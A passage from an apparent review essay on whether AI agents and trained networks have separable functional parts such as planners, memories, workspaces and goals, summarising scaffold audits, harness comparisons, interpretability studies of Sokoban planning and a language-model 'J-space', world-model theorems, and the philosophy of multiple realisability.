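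In another module, connecting a discarded calculation reduced the error by 52%, although the researchers had predicted that it wouldn't help. That result came from a single run on a task chosen to suit the mechanism. The two repairs show that the audit can distinguish a broken mechanism from a missing one, as in the causal reasoning module, which had nothing to repair. But the 36 tasks tested the planner by itself, so they don't show that repairing it would improve the agent's answers.

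The module from the second agent, Aura, had a different fault. It calculates a quantity from integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole. The calculation and a test for telling integration from random noise were both genuine, but a lookup table covered only two of the four data sources, so the running program skipped the test and classified noise as integrated. When Chen and colleagues ran the test separately, it gave noise a score of zero.

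The audit can't show how common such faults are, because it covers one main system that wasn't chosen to be representative. Language-model agents reached the verdicts by reading the code, and nobody measured whether different auditors would agree. The verdicts cite line numbers but are hard to check without knowing the repository. Nine of the 18 modules with no output were never tested in an experiment, by a count from the published tables. A script outside the repository could in principle also use some of these modules.

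### What a global workspace would have to do

Bernard Baars, a psychologist, proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In this theory, contents from different processes compete to enter a workspace with limited capacity, and the workspace broadcasts the winner to all the other processes. A piece of software has this role only if it does the same, which one can test by changing one thing at a time:

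- Changing what a process submits should change what can enter the workspace.
- Strengthening a losing content should let it displace the winner.
- Changing the winner should change what the other processes do.

Suppose the bridge agent had a workspace with room for one message. The search program submits "this page is about another bridge", and the check submits "the designer is missing". If the search program's message wins, the planner should look for a different page and the stopping rule should keep the run going. If an experimenter makes the other message win, the planner should look for the designer instead. A shared file that every process can read wouldn't pass this test, because messages don't have to compete for space in it.

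The audited workspace assigned fixed importance scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then kept only whether each score was at least 0.6. Chen and colleagues gave the modules 200 different contents, and the workspace returned the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, every time. The production code also gave it three made-up objects instead of real data. Because the workspace did not respond to content, it could not select content through competition or convey it by broadcast.

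The content test can distinguish this workspace from a real one with a backup, which ablation alone couldn't do. It applies only to the scaffold, so it doesn't show whether a language model has workspace-like structure among its own activations.

### An agent with declared inputs and outputs

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent designed so that its functions are easier to test. The agent simulates a person using a desktop computer, including the person's limited attention and knowledge. Each process has declared inputs and outputs. These are some of them, slightly simplified.

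| Process | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Screenshot, task, working memory, user's traits | The parts of the screen that the user notices |
| Retrieval | Cues from perception, stored memories | Relevant memories that exist in the store |
| Monitoring | The user's interpretation of events, the objective | A judgement of whether the task is complete |
| Action reasoning | Noticed controls, current intention, recalled procedures | One action |
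| Execution | The chosen action, original screenshot | A mouse or keyboard input |

These restrictions make it possible to trace the effect of a change. For example, Execution receives the original screenshot only to find the target of an action already chosen, and ordinary code rejects any attempt to substitute another. In one demonstration, an agent with an empty memory needed six inputs to open a file manager in an unfamiliar row of icons. With nine stored memories, including what the icons meant and how to open one, it needed one click. According to the records, the agent retrieved the procedure and cited it when choosing the action. However, Chi and colleagues selected this pair of runs during development and ran each condition once.

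They also tested five changes more systematically, by asking the agent to predict 1,208 recorded human actions. Each version made every prediction five times.

| Change to the agent | Exact matches with the human action |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| Later processes see the whole screen | 58.3% |
| No carried-over working memory or retrieval | 56.9% |
| No intermediate intentions | 58.7% |
| Only actions suggested by visible controls | 53.1% |
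| No assessment of the previous action | 53.6% |

Only the two reductions to about 53% were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Limiting the agent to visible controls mainly made it produce more invalid outputs, and the difference disappeared when Chi and colleagues excluded those decisions. The effect of not assessing the previous action remained. That change lost 223 exact matches, and in 106 of them the human had stopped. So a process described as interpreting feedback also helped the simulated user decide when to finish.

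COGENT's long-term store was empty in this experiment, so the retrieval process had nothing to retrieve. Even with memory removed, the agent still received its recent screenshots and actions, which could replace some of its working memory. The small effect of removing memory is therefore weak evidence that COGENT's memory is idle too. Testing a memory requires giving the agent something to remember that it can't find elsewhere.

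That is difficult with a language model, because it has already learned a great deal. Chi and colleagues point out that the model may recognise an icon or work out a procedure even when its explicit memory is empty. Declared inputs control only what the scaffold passes to the model, so they don't remove this prior knowledge.

COGENT's better match to human behaviour may also be partly due to its extra model calls. A simpler agent used a similar number of calls to vote among five proposed actions. The two agents didn't differ significantly in how closely their action sequences resembled people's, although COGENT still came closer to people's overall mix of action types.

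### When the model can do the job itself

Removing a planning component doesn't stop a model from planning, as Liu's experiment with planning instructions suggested. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such a component with four language models in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. The scaffold stored a written plan, which the model could update, and showed it to the model on every turn.

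For weaker models, the planning component kept the run going long enough for the agent to try changing the code, which raised both the success rate and the cost. Stronger models succeeded about as often without it. For them, it mainly cut redundant checking after they had changed the code, which saved money. "Planning" accurately describes the text the component stores, but its effect on the agent depends on the model.

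Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern with tools. Special tools for reading, searching and editing files helped models that were poor at writing command-line instructions. Models that wrote these instructions well could work with the command line alone, at much lower cost.

Training can also move a function into a model while leaving that function dependent on a scaffold. Thangarajah (2026), in *DCAS*, reports that models trained on records from one scaffold, OpenHands, do well there but much worse in others, while the base models without this training don't show this gap. Thangarajah attributes much of the gap to planning, and distinguishes writing a plan before acting from following conventions that structure the work along the way. Training on a small set of examples that included planning improved performance in scaffolds other than the one that produced them. A model's weights can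 therefore store a way of planning that works best when the surrounding software follows familiar conventions.

If capable models supply these functions themselves, elaborate scaffolds should have little advantage over simple ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three scaffolds for coding agents. Claude Code and OpenCode provide specialised tools and long instructions, and they automatically shorten the conversation. mini-SWE-agent provides a command line and little else. Its instructions and tool definitions take up about 800 tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with 16,600 for Claude Code.

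Liu and Han ran seven models in all three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed. They counted how many outcomes switched between success and failure on 45 difficult programming tasks.

| What changed between two runs | Median share of outcomes that switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

On a larger set of tasks, the average success rates of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is good evidence that elaborate scaffolding often adds little to success on such tasks. It doesn't show that planning and tracking progress are unnecessary, since the model may be doing both.

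Another test may show such a substitution. Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that a small Qwen model writes before answering. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by two or three points in the other scaffolds, as one might expect if their extra structure made up for the missing reasoning. But 11 points is only five of the 45 tasks, and Liu and Han calculate that a test with so few tasks would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

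### How much of a score belongs to the scaffold?

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) notes that many evaluations give a single score to a model and scaffold together. One way to separate their effects is to change one and keep the other fixed. In *Agents' Last Exam*, scores varied by 16.8 percentage points across 12 models in one scaffold, by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model, and by 7.2 points across three scaffolds with another model. However, most of these scores came from single runs, as Liu and Han point out. A range also tends to grow with the number of things compared, so 12 models should have a wider range than three scaffolds even if models and scaffolds mattered equally.

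Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found that scaffolds had much larger effects. They analysed 52,168 runs of various models and scaffolds on six benchmarks. On a benchmark that requires planning with a lot of text, MiniMax M3 scored 13% in one scaffold and 87% in another. Changing the scaffold could also reverse the ranking of two models, as these average scores on 45 programming tasks show.

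| Model | In Codex CLI | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

Suppose a team replaces DeepSeek in Codex CLI with MiniMax in OpenCode and its score rises by 26.7 points. If the team changes the model first, the score falls by 5.6 points, then rises by 32.2 when it changes the scaffold, so the whole gain seems to come from the scaffold. If it changes the scaffold first, the score falls by 3.9 points, then rises by 30.6 when it changes the model, so the gain seems to come from the model. Averaging over both orders, as a Shapley value does, assigns 14.2 points to the scaffold and 12.5 to the model. These averages hide the most useful fact, that neither change helped without the other.

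Zhang and colleagues and Liu and Han tested mostly different models and scaffolds, which may explain part of their disagreement. The software that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can also affect scores. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A large difference in scores between scaffolds may therefore have little to do with how well they plan or remember.

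Even detailed records can leave the reason for a difference unclear. On a benchmark of office-like tasks that last several days, the model Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 out of 100 in a scaffold called Pi CLI and 70 in OpenCode. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, the model's reasoning included a plan to act, but its response contained no action. These missing actions can't account for most of the gap, because those runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other Pi CLI runs.

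### Can a failed run be traced to one component?

Failure attribution means finding what caused a particular run to fail. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes a common definition, in which the task is to identify the responsible agent in a group and the decisive step. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a strict score that requires both to be right.

Even finding the step is hard. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in runs from software engineering, computer use and science. Two annotators agreed fairly well on its location, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best of six leading language models found it in only 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained on the annotations did better,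 but some failed runs had no single decisive mistake to find.

Errors are hard to trace partly because they spread. Rahman and colleagues report that a wrong step made the next step roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most resulted from earlier errors, and the errors that started a failure were usually in reasoning or planning. These categories are uncertain, and finer ones made it harder to agree on which function had failed. When two language models classified the mistakes, their agreement was 0.66 for broad families but only 0.30 for specific types.

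Identifying the faulty step also doesn't identify the faulty component. Suppose the bridge agent's first mistake is to approve a draft with the wrong year. The model may have compared the dates incorrectly, the checking instruction may have been unclear, or the scaffold may have cut the date out of the page before it reached the model. An engineer could save the state of the run at that step and replay it several times, changing only one of these. *TelemetrySuffBench* describes methods that use such replays, and others that insert a known fault so that its origin is certain. It also cites a benchmark in which recording agents' inputs as well as their outputs improved attribution by up to 76.5%.

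Sometimes a failure depends on both the model and the scaffold. Liu and Han found that one model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored eight or nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. Some of its responses were cut off at the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the improvement was not statistically significant. If the cut-off responses caused the lower scores, an engineer could fix the agent either by using a model that writes less or by having the scaffold prompt the model to continue.

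## Do trained networks contain separable functional parts?

A trained network has no scaffold code to read, so an observer may be certain only that the agent keeps reaching its goals. The agent structure problem is the question of whether this behaviour implies that the agent contains a planner, a model of the world and a record of its goals.

### Behaving like an agent and being built like one

The research group Dovetail works on this question, and its page *Agent structure problem* traces it within this field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Wentworth made it better known in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), where he offered a bounty for progress. If agent-like behaviour does imply agent-like structure, Dovetail points out, people could estimate how agent-like an AI system is from its behaviour alone. If it doesn't, there could be reliable and useful systems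 that aren't agents inside, which Dovetail expects would be less dangerous.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Altair and colleagues tried to state the question mathematically. They count a system as behaving like an agent if it steers the world towards particular outcomes in many environments. They count it as built like an agent if it has a world model that improves with observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values that selects among the predicted outcomes.

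A giant lookup table is a counterexample. It lists the action a good agent would take after every possible sequence of observations. The table behaves exactly like that agent but contains no model, planner or values.

Such a table would be enormous. If an agent makes one of ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences after 20 steps, and each needs its own row. Altair and colleagues therefore suggest considering only policies (rules that determine what the system does next) whose descriptions are shorter than some limit. A shorter policy that performs as well as the table has to exploit regularities in the table, and those regularities give it some structure. The limit can't be too strict, though, because a ten-line program can't do very much.

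A language model can't be a complete table of replies, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, far more than any network has weights. But a program can be much shorter than a table without being an agent. In a maze without loops, for example, a program that always keeps to the left wall will reach the end. Altair and colleagues exclude such tricks by requiring good performance across a diverse class of environments.

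They would like a formula for the least agent structure a policy could have, given its length, how long it has run and how close it comes to ideal performance. They say this isn't a conjecture yet, because they haven't defined the degree of agent structure. They also allow that some policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure.

Alex Flint, replying to Wentworth, gave a reason to doubt that the three parts must be separate. Suppose an agent has to decide when to leave for the airport. A divided agent would use traffic reports to estimate the probability that the road is jammed, say 80%, and then choose a time. Flint's alternative agent starts with an arbitrary time. It repeatedly draws a possible state of the road at random, scores how well that state fits the reports, and moves the departure time a little towards one that would suit that state, with larger moves for better fits.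 After enough rounds it settles on the same time as the first agent, without ever storing the 80% probability.

Each round still compares possibilities with evidence, so that step could count as modelling, but there is no stored picture of the road that an experimenter could read or replace. Flint concedes that this method generally takes more computation, and suggests that the most efficient agents might be the ones with neatly divided parts. That would fit the pressure on trained networks to do a lot with limited resources, but nobody in the exchange proved it.

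### Recovering a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) answers part of this question mathematically, by proving that an agent that can pursue enough multi-step goals must encode a model of its environment in its policy. This model is a set of estimates of *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. People also use "world model" for anything from video generators to simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

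Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- There are at least two actions, and the agent's policy involves no randomness.
- For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

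The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent.

To see how the proof works, imagine a robot that can push a door, which opens with probability 0.7 each time and then swings shut. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left now and then have the door open on at most *k* of the next ten pushes, or turn right now and then have it open on more than *k*. The robot can't influence the door except by pushing it, so its first turn depends on which result is more likely.

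| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An ideal robot switches from right to left at *k* = 7, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 7/10. The estimate is rough because any true value between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. If the robot is less reliable, with δ = 0.5, it may turn either way when *k* is 6 or 7, and the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

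In general, the error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate. The door goal has a depth of 21, because each push and each result is a sub-goal, as is the first turn. With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 at that depth and 0.05 at a depth of 201. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode the probability to within about 0.14 if it achieves that rate at a depth of 201.

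The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 201, the permitted error is about 0.003, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore be competent without having learned about unlikely outcomes. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for immediate results, its policy doesn't determine any useful bound on the probabilities.

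The experiment used a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the assumptions, allowing agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. For random policies, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

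This is a strong result about information, but it implies little about parts. The procedure uses only the agent's choices of action, so it would work equally well on a giant lookup table with the same behaviour. The table determines the door's probability without having to list it, just as a shop's price list in two currencies determines an exchange rate. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They also recover the environment's real probabilities, which may differ from the agent's beliefs. To recover the beliefs, one would have to assume that the agent already has some and acts near-optimally given them.

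The theorem counts against one reading of Brooks's robots. Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations because the world is its own best model. But if a robot without an explicit model could pursue a wide range of long goals, its policy would still have to encode a model of the world. Finding out whether that model is a separate component requires looking inside the network.

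### Planning in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups have examined networks that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in world model or search procedure. The networks have three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid, one per "channel", and updates them several times before each move. Earlier work found that such networks solve more levels when given extra time before moving, as one would expect of a planner.

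Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, claimed that one of these networks plans, by which they meant that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They first trained linear probes to read two predictions from the activations at each square, the direction from which the player would next enter the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than ones trained on the visible board. The predictions improved while the researchers made the player wait for five steps, as though the network were refining its plan.

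They then tried to change the plan. They made levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They altered the activations to represent "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

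| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Same, random probe | Box takes the long route | Same, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The successes are more impressive because the researchers specified only the start of the long route, and the network had to work out the rest. The weakest result is for boxes in the first layer, since the effect of the random probes varied a lot. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is also weaker than the evidence that it follows them. The evidence for evaluation consists mainly of examples in which the network seems to begin a bad route, abandon it and find another.

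Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained how a similar network constructs its plans. Of its 96 channels, 59 were "path channels", which carried information about future routes. In one path channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

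The weights between path channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a route runs into a wall, the network produces a negative value, which the same weights carry back along the route until that part of the plan disappears. If two good routes start from one square, they suppress each other until only the stronger remains. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to get a network trained on boards ten squares wide to solve a level 40 squares wide, by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

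This is unusually detailed evidence that a trained network can plan. It also suggests that planning and world-modelling share a component. The weights that extend a route to the right encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square that way, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned model of the environment. Removing that knowledge would also stop the network from building the route. The last step, selecting the next move, is more separate. Eight channels take the move from the plan and pass it on, and altering them changed the move in about 99% of cases.

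Some of the network remains unexplained, including 21 channels that the researchers could not label. They did most of the analysis on one network, though they found the same main mechanisms in four others. Sokoban also suits this kind of study because each part of the network's memory corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

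### A workspace without neurons of its own

Language models have no board to line up with their activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began instead with the words a model could say. For each layer ℓ of the model, they calculated

*J*ℓ = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ].

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the token in position *t*. The fraction measures how a small change in those activations affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, and E averages this effect over positions and a thousand prompts. Combining this average with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the layer. Moving the activations in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

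Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. They claim that the J-space serves as a global workspace, holding content that many other processes can use. They also claim that it is needed for reporting and flexible reasoning but not for routine processing.

The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so changing them predictably changes the model's reports. The tests of reasoning are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the question or the answer. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time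 in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the answer. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some trace of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

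Gurnee and colleagues also represented each intermediate idea without using the J-space, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the idea. They split each average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part across 90 questions.

| Part of the representation swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
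| The remainder, with the idea's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation in the representation. The rest of the representation also lost most of its effect when it couldn't act through the J-space, so the J-space seems to carry the information that this kind of reasoning uses. The researchers computed the directions by averaging over unrelated text and did not adjust them to make the swaps work, so there is less risk that an alignment map is performing the computation credited to the network.

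The researchers tested whether many processes use the same content by applying one swap, such as France for China, to questions about capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps failed more often when the original idea was only weakly present in the J-space. Number swaps were among the failures, perhaps because the model does simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or because the directions for number words don't match how it represents numbers.

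The claim that routine processing is separate rests on another set of swaps. When the researchers exchanged the directions for Spanish and French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. This doesn't quite show that answering questions about the language and continuing the text use different components, because the researchers made the change only at the question's tokens, so the Spanish passage remained available to the model as it wrote.

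A second experiment is less open to that doubt. Changing the line-length numbers in the J-space at every position didn't affect where the model broke lines when it continued a text with lines of even width, but it did alter the model's answer when it had to state a line's length. The model had to keep track of the length in both tasks, but the number appeared in the J-space only when the model was asked for it.

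Gurnee and colleagues invited a commentary from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which points out an important difference between the J-space and the brain's workspace. Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts that particular neurons with long connections make up the human workspace. The J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Researchers can alter what it holds without altering the rest, but they couldn't remove it by deleting a group of neurons. It therefore meets a criterion for a separate process better than a criterion for a separate module.

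Its boundary is also approximate, because the method finds only ideas that correspond to single tokens, and the number of directions an activation may combine is partly the researchers' choice. A language model has no obviously separate input processors to compete for the workspace, and it doesn't broadcast content through recurrent loops, so Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole architecture the theory describes.

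### Dividing up the weights

Those studies began with a function, such as planning or reporting, and looked for what carries it out. Parameter decomposition instead divides a network's weights into pieces without a list of functions, and researchers then work out what each piece does. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced one such method.

Their method looks for pieces that meet three requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A tiny network shows why all three matter. Suppose it doubles its first input and triples its second, and usually only one input differs from zero. Its weights are

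*W* = [2, 0; 0, 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Here are three ways of dividing them.

| Pieces | Pieces needed when only the first input is active | Complexity of each piece |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 3] | 1 | One operation |
| [1, 0; 0, 1.5], used twice | 2 | Two operations |
| The whole of *W* | 1 | Two operations |

All three divisions add up to *W*. The second is bad because the network always needs both pieces, and the third is bad because its single piece does two unrelated jobs. Only the first separates doubling from tripling. In a real network, the method has to balance these requirements, and the pieces can spread across several layers.

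This method required a lot of computation, since each piece could be as large as the whole network, and it was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used smaller pieces and trained a function to predict how much each one matters for a given input. They then scaled down the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and checked that the output stayed the same. This tests more combinations than removing one piece at a time, which reduces the risk of overlooking a piece because another can do its job.

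Both papers used small networks built to have known mechanisms, so the researchers could check their results. Later in 2025, Christensen and Riggs applied a version of the second method to language models in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In a toy model, the method recovered a known two-step mechanism for continuing repeated text. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, it found pieces related to ideas such as golf and basketball. These results fall far short of finding a planner, which might consist of hundreds of such pieces. Researchers would still have to decide which pieces belong together.

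The approach could reveal a division that no psychologist or engineer would have proposed. But the three requirements are a choice, and they favour pieces that are active on some inputs and inactive on others. The approach is therefore better suited to finding knowledge about golf than to finding an operation that the network performs on every input.

### Networks trained to be modular

Researchers can also train a network to have the parts they want. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues divided each layer of a language model into four "experts" that correspond to brain networks associated with language, logical reasoning, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Ordinary mixture-of-experts language models also send different tokens to different experts, but their developers usually don't decide what each expert is for.

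AlKhamissi and colleagues first used a small set of examples to train each expert in its own subject, then trained the whole model on much more varied material. The experts stayed specialised after this broader training. For example, removing the logic expert particularly harmed the model's performance in mathematics. Users could also change the model's style of answer by favouring one expert over another.

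So a network can have modules that match a list of functions chosen in advance and still be useful. The first stage of training put these modules there, so they aren't evidence that networks develop such modules on their own. The experts also divide thinking by subject rather than by the functions that make up an agent. Planning a proof and planning a difficult conversation would presumably involve different experts, so even this model might not have a single component for planning.

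### Have goals been separated from planning?

By Sternberg's criterion, an agent's goals and its planning are separate if one can change each without changing the other. Experiments so far come closest to meeting this criterion for what might be called the agent's current target, the thing it is trying to reach at the moment.

Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a rhyming couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". The model's J-space already contained "fight" before it began the second line, and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the J-space, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The model adjusted the preceding word to suit the new target, but it was still trying to write a rhyming couplet, so the swap changed the target without changing the goal it served.

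In 2023, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the location of the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by altering them. Some channels in the Sokoban network similarly represent where the targets are. Changing such a channel is like moving the cheese or the target on the board, and leaves the agent's goal the same.

The Sokoban network is evidence against a clean separation for goals in the fuller sense. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the values in its path channels also serve as evaluations of each route, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the stronger route wins. If so, the same channels contain both the plan and its evaluation. They present the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

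The network's preference for short routes is even harder to separate from its planning process. Training penalised the network by 0.1 points for every step, but the researchers found no lower value for longer routes in the path channels. The network usually chooses a short route because its planning process extends every route at about the same speed, so a short one connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Part of the network's apparent goal is therefore a consequence of how it plans, and nobody could change that preference without changing the planning process.

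Language models show a hint of more separation. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to explain ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model also behaved better when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. This is evidence that something like a value can depend on representations that researchers can find and remove. It would be evidence that the value is separate from planning only if the model could still plan equally well for other goals without those representations.

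Researchers could run a better test by training one Sokoban network to pursue two opposite goals, pushing boxes onto the targets when a signal is on and keeping them off the targets when it is off. If replacing a single internal state reversed the goal, and the network still built routes as successfully as before with the same weights, its goals and planning would be separable in the relevant sense. Because the signal would encourage the network to store its goal separately, this result would show only that training can produce the separation. A network trained for a single goal might still lack it.

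## What does multiple realisability show about AI agents?

Multiple realisability is the thesis that physically different kinds of thing can realise the same function or mental state. Philosophers have used it in arguments about minds and brains since the 1960s. It also seems to bear on AI, because if planning and remembering depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of, software should be able to plan and remember as well as a brain can. The thesis supports a conclusion of this kind, but a weaker one than people often draw.

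### The argument

In "Psychological Predicates" (1967), Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. On that theory, anything that can be hungry must be capable of the same physical state, whether it is a mammal, an octopus or a creature from another planet. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to scientific laws. Together, their reasoning runs as follows:

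1. A person and an octopus can both be hungry.
2. When they are hungry, their nervous systems are in physical states of different kinds.
3. If hunger were one kind of physical state, every hungry creature would be in a state of that kind.
4. So hunger is not one kind of physical state.
5. Reducing the laws of psychology to those of physics would require matching each psychological kind with one physical kind.
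6. The only physical match for hunger is a list: this state in people, or that state in octopuses, and so on.
7. Such a list is not a kind that physical laws describe.
8. So the laws of psychology do not reduce to those of physics.

Fodor compared psychology with economics. People have paid with coins, cheques and strings of shells. An economic law about payments can cover them all, although these objects have no interesting physical properties in common.

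Putnam concluded that a mental state is a functional state, identified by its causes and effects. In 1988 he used the same reasoning against his own theory, arguing that different computational states could realise the same belief. Similarly, if two algorithms can both produce plans in an agent, planning is not identical to either algorithm.

### What the argument does and does not establish

The conclusion, step 4, is that mental kinds are not brain kinds. People often treat two other claims as part of it: that psychologists can ignore the brain, and that machines could have minds.

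In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) explain why multiple realisability doesn't entitle psychologists to ignore the brain. It supports ontological autonomy, the claim that psychological kinds are not physical kinds, but not methodological autonomy, the claim that one can and must study the mind without studying the brain.

Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. No physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about pawn strategy from what the pieces are made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching would benefit from noticing that the front-row pieces are all the same size and shape, which suggests that they move the same way. Psychologists are in the position of the person who doesn't know the rules, and so are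 researchers who study trained networks.

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as, at best, implementations of the symbolic rules that psychologists had already proposed. McGrath and Russin reply that psychologists rarely specify a function completely before looking for its realiser. If a language model implements sentence structure, the way it does so may show that linguists had described that structure wrongly.

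The claim that machines could have minds also needs further premises. Steps 1 to 4 of Putnam's argument would still hold if all the realisers were living tissue, so one must show that electronic realisers could perform the relevant functions. Even that would show only that some machine could have a mind, and would leave open whether any existing machine does.

### Are the realisers really different?

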